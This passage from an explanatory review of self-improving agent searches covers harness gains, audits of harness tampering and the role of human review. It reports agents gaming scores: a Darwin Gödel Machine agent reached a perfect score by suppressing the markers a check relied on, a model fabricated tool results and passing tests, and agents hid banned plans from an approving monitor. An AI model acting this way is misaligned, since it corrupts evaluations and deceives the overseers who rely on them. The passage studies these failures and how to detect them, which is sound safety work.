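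This finding applies mainly to written advice, because the study's meta agents could change skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories, but not the tools or the control loop. Writing advice such as "filter for finished events first" is much easier than rewriting the code that manages an agent's prompt, so the result doesn't show that a small model could run a Meta-Harness search.

The task agent mattered more. The table shows each model's success rate with the original harness and its best rate with an updated one. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of tool use.

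| Task agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
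| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench but much less so on SkillsBench, where the weakest model gained as much as Opus and Qwen3-235B gained the least.

The gains are also slightly too high because each is the best result from three meta agents. If luck alone moved each result by about two points, the best of three would show an average gain of about 1.7 points even if the updates were useless. The Claude models' gains of two or three points on SWE-bench may therefore be mostly noise, but Qwen3-235B's 19-point gain is not.

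Weak models often fail to benefit from stored skills because they often don't open them, or don't follow the advice when they do. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25 per cent of its attempts, compared with about 96 per cent for Opus. When it did open one, a model acting as judge found that it followed the advice 14 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Opus. Its average score for following the skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after opening it to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. A weak agent may therefore gain more from a rule that the code enforces than from better-written advice.

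### When has search helped?

Search has helped most when the starting harness had an obvious weakness. In VeRO, the largest improvement on GAIA was 11.5 points for an agent with four tools and a 25-line prompt, and 6.9 points for one with six tools and a 140-line prompt. Shah and Kathrotia's large gain also came from a bare harness. A company should expect less from a search if experienced engineers have already spent months on its harness.

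Performance on the task also has to depend on the harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. They therefore tried long games, where an agent has to work out the rules as it plays and gets frequent feedback. They used harness scaling, which adapts the harness to each game separately.

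In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, agents explore unfamiliar worlds without instructions. The score compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. Every agent could take up to 2,000 actions. Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a harness built for such games, but turned off its ability to improve its memory.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
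| Agent can update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also change skills, tools and other code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus, changing the whole harness raised the score on 19 games and lowered it on four, compared with the fixed harness. The agents wrote tools for themselves, such as one that shows what changed between two images of the game. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 with the fixed harness to a perfect 100.

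Agents had 12 hours for each of five EdgeBench games, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, and started from Claude Code or Codex. After adaptation, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The adapted harness did better in seven of the ten combinations of game and model. The budgets were matched and the starting harnesses were good, so neither extra attempts nor a weak starting harness can explain the gains.

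However, the agent rewrote its harness for one game while playing that game, and the final score was the best it had reached. The harnesses did not have to work on anything new, so the results don't show that a harness from one game would help in the next. They do support letting an agent adapt to a long task while it works, as long as it gets reliable feedback.

A search seems to need a model that already has some success at the task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports test scores of 0.98 and 1.00 on unseen levels of two simple puzzle games, but no improvement on NetHack, where its model made too little progress for the scores to guide a search. In the EdgeBench version of NetHack, Opus 4.8, a stronger model, improved from 44.3 to 61.3 when it could change its harness. The two studies scored the game differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

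A model can also become too good for the search to help. According to Wang and colleagues, VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5, so a better harness could not raise the score. For their own experiments, Wang and colleagues chose weaker models that could make progress but still failed often. The gain from 43.3 to 77.5 therefore depends on how capable the model already is, and a company that upgrades its model may no longer need the harness it paid to discover.

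## What happens when an agent can edit the harness that scores it?

The comparisons so far assume that each evaluation harness measured what it was supposed to. An agent that edits code can break that assumption, whether or not anyone intends it. In September 2026, researchers used a language model to audit the records of five systems, and it flagged between 18 and 85 per cent of their iterations for harness tampering. False alarms could account for many of those findings. But in one well-documented case, an agent got a perfect score by disabling a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to detect.

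### Three ways a score can mislead

Suppose a bug-fixing agent's score rises from 40 to 60 per cent, although the agent is no better at fixing bugs in general. One possible cause is overfitting, where the evaluation harness counts the fixes correctly but the new design suits the bugs in the search set better than other bugs.

Another possible cause is a flaw in a fixed evaluator, where the scoring code runs as written but gives credit for something other than the intended work. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which coding agents searched a repository's history for the fix that a person had already made. Command-line agents opened leaked reference solutions even though the prompt forbade it. In another case, a search produced programs that looked up the expected answers, so they passed every visible test but failed on new inputs.

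Researchers can create such a flaw by accident. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an answer-key leak in the code of both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The leak alone doesn't show that any agent used the answers. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score on its training tasks.

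The score can also rise because an edit changed the evaluator or the records it relies on. For example, an otherwise useful change might include two lines that replace the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The saved score then no longer depends on how many bugs the agent fixes.

Researchers need different tests to find these problems. New tasks will usually reveal overfitting, but they may not reveal a flaw in the evaluator, because they can have the same flaw, such as a repository history that contains the answer. No choice of tasks will reveal an evaluator that always reports 1.0, so somebody has to read the code or rescore the agent's work with the original evaluator.

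### Why a search keeps inflated scores

A search doesn't need a model that is trying to cheat in order to end up with a tampered evaluator. Suppose the agent can edit its scoring code, and one edit in 100 happens to inflate the score, perhaps through a simple bug. Over 80 iterations, the chance of at least one such edit is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{80}\approx 0.55$$

The search then treats the inflated score as a success. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, an agent that solves 40 per cent of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.27. If its score is wrongly recorded as 100 per cent, its weight is 0.99, so it is almost four times as likely to become a parent.

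The Hyperagents formula would magnify the error because it compares each agent with the average of the top three. If three agents had false scores of 100 per cent, that average would be 100 per cent. If none of the agents had children yet, an agent with a true score of 40 per cent would then have a weight of about 0.002, compared with 0.5 for each of those three. Neither system is supposed to let agents edit the official scores, so this shows only what the formulas would do if a score were false.

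An agent's descendants inherit its edit to the harness along with the rest of its code. An edit that makes an agent worse normally lowers its descendants' scores, so the search gradually moves away from it. If an edit makes the harness always return 1.0, the search moves toward it instead. Later edits that do harm also score 1.0, so a gate that rejects regressions would not catch them.

Some systems reduce this pressure by using separate scores. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, each agent works to raise a public score, while the outer search uses a private score to choose between agents.

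The problem is older than agents that rewrite their own harnesses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying to earn a numerical reward, Everitt and colleagues (2021) studied reward tampering, which means interfering with whatever produces the reward. Roger and colleagues (2023) built benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, which means interfering with the measurements people use to judge success. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) extend these ideas to the whole process of self-improvement. They argue that tampering is a bigger problem there because a bad edit can stay in the code and affect every later version.

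### What the audit counts as tampering

The audit treats all the edits that an agent makes in one iteration as a single change. To count as a finding, a change must cause an identifiable breach of some obligation. Wang and colleagues say where each breach happens by assigning it to one of five roles in the search:

- **Execution:** loading, configuring or running a version of the agent
- **Evaluation:** turning the results of a run into a score or judgement
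- **Selection:** deciding which versions to keep, reject or build on
- **Recording:** saving versions, results or decisions
- **Propagation:** passing versions, memories or other information to a later iteration

They then label the breach with one of seven obligations. The examples in the table are illustrations for a bug-fixing agent.

| Obligation | What has to be true | An edit that would break it |
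|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | Counting a bug as fixed whenever the agent has changed a file |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 when the real figure was 0.4 |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its rules | Retrying failed bugs when the rules allow one attempt |
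| Authorisation and access | The agent stays within its permissions | Reading the hidden tests |
| Integrity of protected items | Protected files and data keep their required contents | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | Giving a new version the score of an old one |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Leaving timed-out bugs out of the average |

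This definition is broad because the labels depend only on the difference between the code before and after the change, not on what the model intended or whether the change helped the agent. Leaving timed-out bugs out of the average would raise the score, and giving a new version an old score might lower it, but both count. The share of iterations with findings is therefore not the share with inflated scores.

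### How good are the auditors?

Real changes aren't labeled to show which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues planted their own edits. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each recorded change they took from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to have the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For instance, one might average the scores of all tasks, while the other averages only the scores of tasks that finished.

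This method hides the planted edits among real ones, as they would be in practice, but the testers know which edits were planted. Because the same model wrote both halves of each pair, an auditor can't identify the tampering by its writing style. People also checked the quality of some examples.

Wang and colleagues gave the auditors two jobs. In classification, the auditor had to decide whether particular lines were tampering. In localisation, it had to search the entire change for tampering and give the line numbers. The test sets contained 1,765 examples for classification and 1,801 for localisation. In the table of main results, every column of figures after the first is from localisation.

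| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampering edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Correct role | Correct obligation | Cost of localisation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 7.8% | 13.6% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the job | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 59.2% | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 16.4% | $14.70 |
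| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 35.0% | 40.1% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | 26.4% | 32.5% | $68.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 53.3% | 55.2% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 40.2% | 46.0% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 43.5% | 53.0% | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 49.2% | 61.3% | $244.00 |

The best models were right about nine times in ten when they knew which lines to examine, but searching a whole change was harder. Training mostly taught the small Qwen model to flag edits, whether or not they were harmful. It found 83 per cent of the tampering but also flagged 81 per cent of the harmless edits. A simple classifier based on the words in the code was 56 per cent accurate, little better than guessing, so an auditor seems to need some understanding of what the code does.

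Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the audit of real runs, mainly because it was cheap. It classified almost as well as Claude Opus 5, and its localisation run cost about 3 per cent as much as Sol's. It was much less reliable at explaining what was wrong. The role and obligation scores count a missed edit as a wrong answer, but even among the edits Luna found, it named the correct role only about 54 per cent of the time and the correct obligation about 61 per cent.

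Luna also belongs to the same family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits. Sol may write the kind of tampering that Luna is most likely to flag, so Luna could do worse on edits by other models, such as those Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The table shows no clear sign of a same-family advantage, since Claude Opus 5 did best at classification and was close to Sol at localisation.

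### What the audit found in real runs

Luna audited every iteration in the main self-improvement runs that each system's developers had released. Wang and colleagues left out the comparison runs, such as those without an archive. They refer to Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search as ADAS, short for Automated Design of Agentic Systems. They included ScientistOne, an automated research system, as a borderline case because its agents edit the files and settings for their experiments but don't evolve their own harness.

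| System | Iterations with a finding | Average findings per iteration | Total findings | Prominent role | Prominent obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Execution (42%) | Procedural integrity (41%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluation (59%) | Procedural integrity (50%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording (30%) | Representational fidelity (27%) |
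| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | Execution (41%) | Not given |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluation (38%) | Provenance (48%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tampering is widespread and takes different forms in different systems. An auditor that looks only for altered scores would miss many of the findings in ADAS. But Luna often gets the labels wrong, and two of the systems had very few findings. The 41 per cent for execution in ScientistOne is just seven findings. The audit is better evidence that Luna reacts differently to the five systems than of how each one fails.

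### Early findings in the final agents

Wang and colleagues also looked at whether tampering survives the search. At each iteration, they identified the best agent so far, traced its ancestors and counted the findings still active in its code. The final best agents averaged 5.2 active findings in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The researchers couldn't trace the ancestry of ADAS agents because the released records don't show which design came from which.

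In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings entered the code in the first ten iterations and were still there after 80 to 100. The shorter searches, which ran for up to 20 iterations, accumulated far fewer findings. Some of their final agents had none, including AFlow's agent for the programming benchmark HumanEval.

These results fit the argument that selection keeps tampered agents, but they don't establish it. Children inherit nearly all of their parents' code, so harmless early edits will often survive too. In Hyperagents, where the average was 0.94 findings per iteration, a line of five or six changes would contain about 5.2 findings even if tampering had no effect on selection. Showing that selection favours tampering would require comparing the changes that led to the best agents with those that the search abandoned. A higher rate of tampering among the best agents'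 ancestors would be much stronger evidence than the totals.

Early findings that persist are still a practical concern. If a finding is real, the faulty edit may be hard to remove after 80 iterations because later code depends on it. The scores that guided those iterations may also be wrong.

### How many of the findings are real?

A small error rate per edit can produce a large one per iteration, because one flagged edit is enough to flag the whole iteration. Luna flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless planted edits. If it makes such mistakes independently, the chance that it flags a clean iteration with $n$ edits is

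$$1-(1-0.063)^n$$

This is 6.3 per cent with one edit, about 48 per cent with ten, and about 73 per cent with 20, almost the same as the rate for Hyperagents. Wang and colleagues note that real changes often contain many edits across several files, so ten is not an extreme assumption.

The average number of findings allows a better estimate, because it doesn't require the errors to be independent. Suppose an iteration has $n$ edits and $t$ of them are tampering. If Luna did as well on real edits as on planted ones, the expected number of findings would be

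$$F=0.749\,t+0.063\,(n-t)$$

which gives

$$t=\frac{F-0.063\,n}{0.686}$$

The next table applies this formula to the three systems with the most findings per iteration.

| System | Real tampering edits per iteration, if each iteration has 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 1.17 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Hyperagents | 0.91 | 0.45 | About 0 |

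The same findings could mean tampering happens in most iterations or hardly ever, depending on how many edits an iteration contains. Three harmless edits per iteration would be enough to explain all the findings for AFlow, and five for ScientistOne. The ranking of the systems may also partly reflect the size of their changes. AFlow chooses from a narrow range of edits, so an auditor has less code to flag than with a self-modifying agent.

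The true false-alarm rate could be lower than 6.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues designed the harmless planted edits to resemble tampering, and most ordinary edits, such as a clearer error message, are probably easier to recognise as harmless. The AFlow result gives this some support, because a rate of 6.3 per cent would produce more findings than Luna reported if the iterations usually contained five edits. Luna misses about a quarter of the planted tampering, so some unflagged iterations may contain real cases.

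But the planted examples also make Luna look more dependable than it would be if tampering were rare. If half the edits were tampering, about 92 per cent of its flags would be correct. If only five in 100 were tampering, it would flag about four of those and about six harmless edits, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The best check is for people to read the findings. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand to see whether its performance on the planted edits carried over to real ones. This inspection was separate from the quality check on the planted examples. The main text leaves the details to a supplement and does not give the sample size or the share of findings that held up. The percentages for the five systems are therefore best read as the share of iterations that Luna flagged, not as rates of confirmed tampering.

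The audit's results are less certain for ADAS and ScientistOne than for the other systems. None of the planted edits came from either of them, so Luna's error rates on their code are unknown. One of the two had the highest rate in the audit.

### What can a finding mean in ADAS?

The ADAS figure is surprising because its meta agent has so little to tamper with. The meta agent writes only the function that answers a task. Separate code runs that function, compares its answers with the correct ones and saves the score. The meta agent does not change during the search.

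Some of the findings may be faults in how a design does its task. A function might collect opinions from five "experts" but use only four, or run a "verification" step without using the result. Luna could reasonably classify either as a breach of procedure in running the agent, which would fit the most prominent labels for ADAS. An engineer would want to know about these faults, but they don't change how the evaluation harness scores the answers, so the evaluator would be intact under the three-way distinction.

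More serious findings are also possible. The function is ordinary Python code, so unless the evaluation harness isolates it, it could reach files or data it isn't supposed to use. The published totals don't show how many of the 145 findings were of this kind.

The findings are also spread more evenly than chance would predict. If 145 findings had fallen at random across the roughly 130 iterations that the averages imply, about 67 per cent of the iterations would have had at least one. In fact, 85 per cent did. Something common to nearly all the iterations may be prompting about one finding each time. It could be a real fault that keeps recurring, or a feature of ADAS that Luna repeatedly misunderstands. One possible cause is that each design is a complete new function, so the auditor has no small edit to compare with the earlier code.

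Hyperagents presents a similar puzzle. The evaluator is outside the code that the agent can edit, yet Luna placed 59 per cent of its Hyperagents findings, about 250, in the evaluation role.

Wang and colleagues assign roles by what a piece of code does, regardless of which component contains it. If the score tracker that Hyperagents agents wrote for themselves omitted a bad result, the official score would still be correct, but the meta agent would plan its next edit from misleading information. Some of the agents' tasks also involve evaluation, such as judging papers or grading maths solutions, and Luna may have put edits to the code for these tasks in the same category. A third explanation is that Luna assigned the wrong role, as it often did with planted edits.

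The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that the progress in these systems isn't mostly fake. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench search and ran it on Polyglot, a benchmark that this search hadn't used. It solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. A false entry in the records of the SWE-bench search couldn't have caused that gain. The gain was smaller when the best agent from the Polyglot search was run on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Neither test would rule out a flaw that both evaluations shared, such as the answer-key leak.

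The developers' account of the Darwin Gödel Machine is much more reassuring than the audit. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, reports that reviews of the changes found only attempts to improve coding ability. Both accounts could be right, because an edit meant to improve coding can still leave a record incomplete. But the difference between them is a good reason to have people check the flagged edits.

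### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

The developers found one clear case of tampering, in a side experiment. When the prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Sakana AI explains that these false logs became part of the agent's prompt, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

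The agent had made up a result but hadn't yet changed how it was scored. Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search of 150 iterations to see whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix the problem. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that makes up tool results in one task will probably do so in others.

Each task was worth up to two points. An agent could earn the first point by not making up any tool use. Only an agent with no detected cases of made-up tool use could earn the second point, which depended on whether it used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

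To detect false tool use, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever it called a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the functions that checked for them.

One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later versions tried methods such as removing false tool results from the model's text. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had changed how it logged tool calls so that the markers used by the check no longer appeared. The model could still make up results, but the check could no longer detect them.

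This case shows that the boundary between exploiting a flaw and changing the evaluator isn't always clear. The agent never edited the scoring functions and couldn't see them. But those functions relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could disable the measurement by editing that code. Part of the evaluator was, in effect, inside the agent, so protecting the scoring functions was not enough.

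Hiding the functions still seems to have helped, because Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see them, though they don't give figures. The experiment can't show how often tampering happens in general, since it was one search with three tasks and an unusual score. It was separate from the main coding runs, so it is probably not part of the audit's 63.1 per cent.

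A search that returned its highest scorer would have chosen the agent with the disabled check over the one that had partly solved the problem. The developers discovered the tampering because the archive keeps a record of every code change. Sakana AI says the tampering was easy to detect in this case, but that more work is needed to prevent it.

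## What does human review contribute, and what is lost without it?

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine caught the disabled check by reading the agent's code changes, but reading code changes is only part of a reviewer's job. Automated checks can replace some parts of that job much better than others. They are good at enforcing decisions somebody has already made, such as a spending limit. They are much worse at working out what an agent should aim for, and nobody can hold them responsible when the agent causes harm.

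Suppose a company runs a search to improve its customer-service agent, and an engineer reviews each new version before it goes live. The engineer may do any of these jobs:

- decide what the score should measure
- notice when the score stops measuring it
- judge why a change helped
- refuse a change that gives the agent more access than it needs
- remember why an old rule exists
- answer for the result if something goes wrong
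- stop the search

### How much review still happens

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that told its engineers to use AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data run to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests. By then the company labelled around 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

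The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the change carefully, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

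He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be hard to maintain, so they are weak evidence that the lost review was worthless. The study also covers only ordinary product code at one company that was keen on AI. A fault in an evaluation harness would be harder to find with these measures, because people are unlikely to undo a change that raised the score.

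The AI company Anthropic works on a much larger scale. Its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how the company oversees its agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured.

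Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The models could overrate Claude's part in a project or miss supervision that left no written trace. The definition, as Mint reports it, doesn't specify how closely the supervisor has to check the work.

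About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious cases each week, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records per thousand, so people saw roughly one record in every one to two million by this route. The researchers who assign the work presumably look at many more. None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss.

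Teams have a strong reason to cut review further. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company described as an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes up a share $p$ of a project and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

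If writing takes 70 per cent of the time and review takes the rest, making the writing ten times faster makes the whole project only 2.7 times faster. Even instant writing would make it only 3.3 times faster, so any further gain has to come from faster review or less of it.

### Deciding what the score should measure

An automated search needs a score, and somebody has to choose it. *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (LithosAI, 2026) describes ALP, a commercial system for improving agents that are already serving customers. Each session samples recent customer requests and tries edits to the agent's code, from new prompts to different combinations of models. A language model judges the answers, and the search keeps the versions with the best combinations of pass rate and cost. The company using ALP writes the judge's instructions, and a person decides whether a new version goes live,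 although ALP's developers call it fully autonomous.

In the paper's example instructions, the judge must check whether the agent addressed the user's request and whether its response is factually correct. An agent that grants an unjustified $40 refund and accurately reports it could pass both checks, even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly. A model might suggest questions to add, but someone who knows the business has to decide how much an unjustified refund matters.

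ALP's published results don't test the judge, because LithosAI scored the system with the ordinary pass-or-fail tests of two coding benchmarks. The pass rate rose from 64.0 to 80.1 per cent on command-line tasks and from 75.8 to 79.0 per cent on bug fixing, while the cost per task fell by more than half. Each result comes from a single search and was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. LithosAI warns that a model judge can give the same attempt different scores, and suggests averaging several judgements. Averaging would reduce random error, but it wouldn't help if the judge's instructions left out something important.

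Designing a good score can take considerable work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train small language models out of bad habits, such as deception or agreeing with whatever the user believes. They chose three to five benchmarks for each habit, and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each:

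$$c=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The researchers then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ values together and takes the $n$th root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring one benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The agents did all the searching, but the search was useful partly because people had designed the score carefully.

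### Noticing when the score stops measuring it

Automated checks can do part of a human reviewer's job. Models can find many of the edits that tamper with a harness, though they also raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers, and it confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a banned plan from the model that approved the code.

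These all broke rules that people had written. A monitor is less likely to detect that the rules have become inadequate, for instance because customers have started asking for something new. The monitor was also the same model as the researchers it was checking, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but only if they look. *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs for a client, 30 per cent of which contained errors. When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were led to believe the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong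 figure. Trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work, on the experiment's assumption that each error leads to 600 minutes of work.

The reviewers received these costs in a prompt, which suggests that they were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how people behave. It does show how too much trust can lead reviewers to miss a mistake they are able to find. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, they corrected it. Reviewers could become similarly complacent about the next version after a search has produced 50 good ones in a row.

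*Counting the Bandages* also cites research in which misleading information attached to a code change made model reviewers miss faults. Removing the information restored their performance, but warning them about it did not. A meta agent usually explains why its edit should help, so it may be better for reviewers to examine the code before reading the explanation.

### Judging why a change helped

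A program can often establish which edit raised a score. ALP makes only one edit at each step, so a gain is easier to trace to its cause, and it then tests whether two useful edits work together. It is much harder for a program to establish whether the agent's interpretation of the result is correct.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished research papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data don't fit the assumptions of a model for tabular data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and access to the internet and specialised processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing for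 a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent studying tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its main examples.

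The agents had already received many of the same criticisms from AI reviewers. One reviewer was a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision, and it too pointed out that the examples looked hand-picked. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but the experiments themselves needed to change. The experts therefore helped mainly by recognising which faults ruined the paper.

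The same mistake could easily happen in a harness search. An AI reviewer might note that a new version was tested on only 12 bugs, that one prompt is wordy and that a variable has a confusing name. The first point could make the result meaningless, and the other two hardly matter.

This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell a good paper from a bad one or would have rejected any paper.

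### Refusing permissions and stopping the run

Code is better than people at enforcing a fixed limit, because a person checking permissions by hand would sooner or later miss one. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the final benchmark out of their agents' reach, so they did not have to trust the agents to stay away from it. The evaluator also scored only methods whose code a monitor had approved, and an agent that edited its code had to get approval again.

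A person has to decide where the limit should be, because no benchmark score can settle that. Suppose the search finds that the customer-service agent resolves more complaints if it can issue refunds without a manager's approval. An acceptance gate that considers only the score will accept the change because the score goes up. A fixed rule that refuses all such requests will also refuse the reasonable ones. Somebody has to judge whether faster service is worth the risk of fraud.

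Simple rules can end a run. Chen and colleagues' agents stopped after 48 hours or when their results levelled off, and ALP stops when it runs out of money or has gone several rounds without progress. Automation is also the only practical way to stop a dangerous action at Anthropic's scale of a billion decisions a month, which is more than 370 every second.

These rules don't test whether the search is going in a sensible direction. For example, a false score of 100 per cent leaves no room for improvement, so the search will stop as if it had succeeded. The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also judged poorly when to stop. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. An experienced supervisor might have told them to start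 again on the second day.

### Remembering why a rule exists

Agents can keep better records than most engineers do. Chakrabarti's comments on instructions are one example. Chen and colleagues went further and made each agent explain its method, reasons and data in a short paper before training a model. The system locked this paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a reason afterwards to fit the score. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

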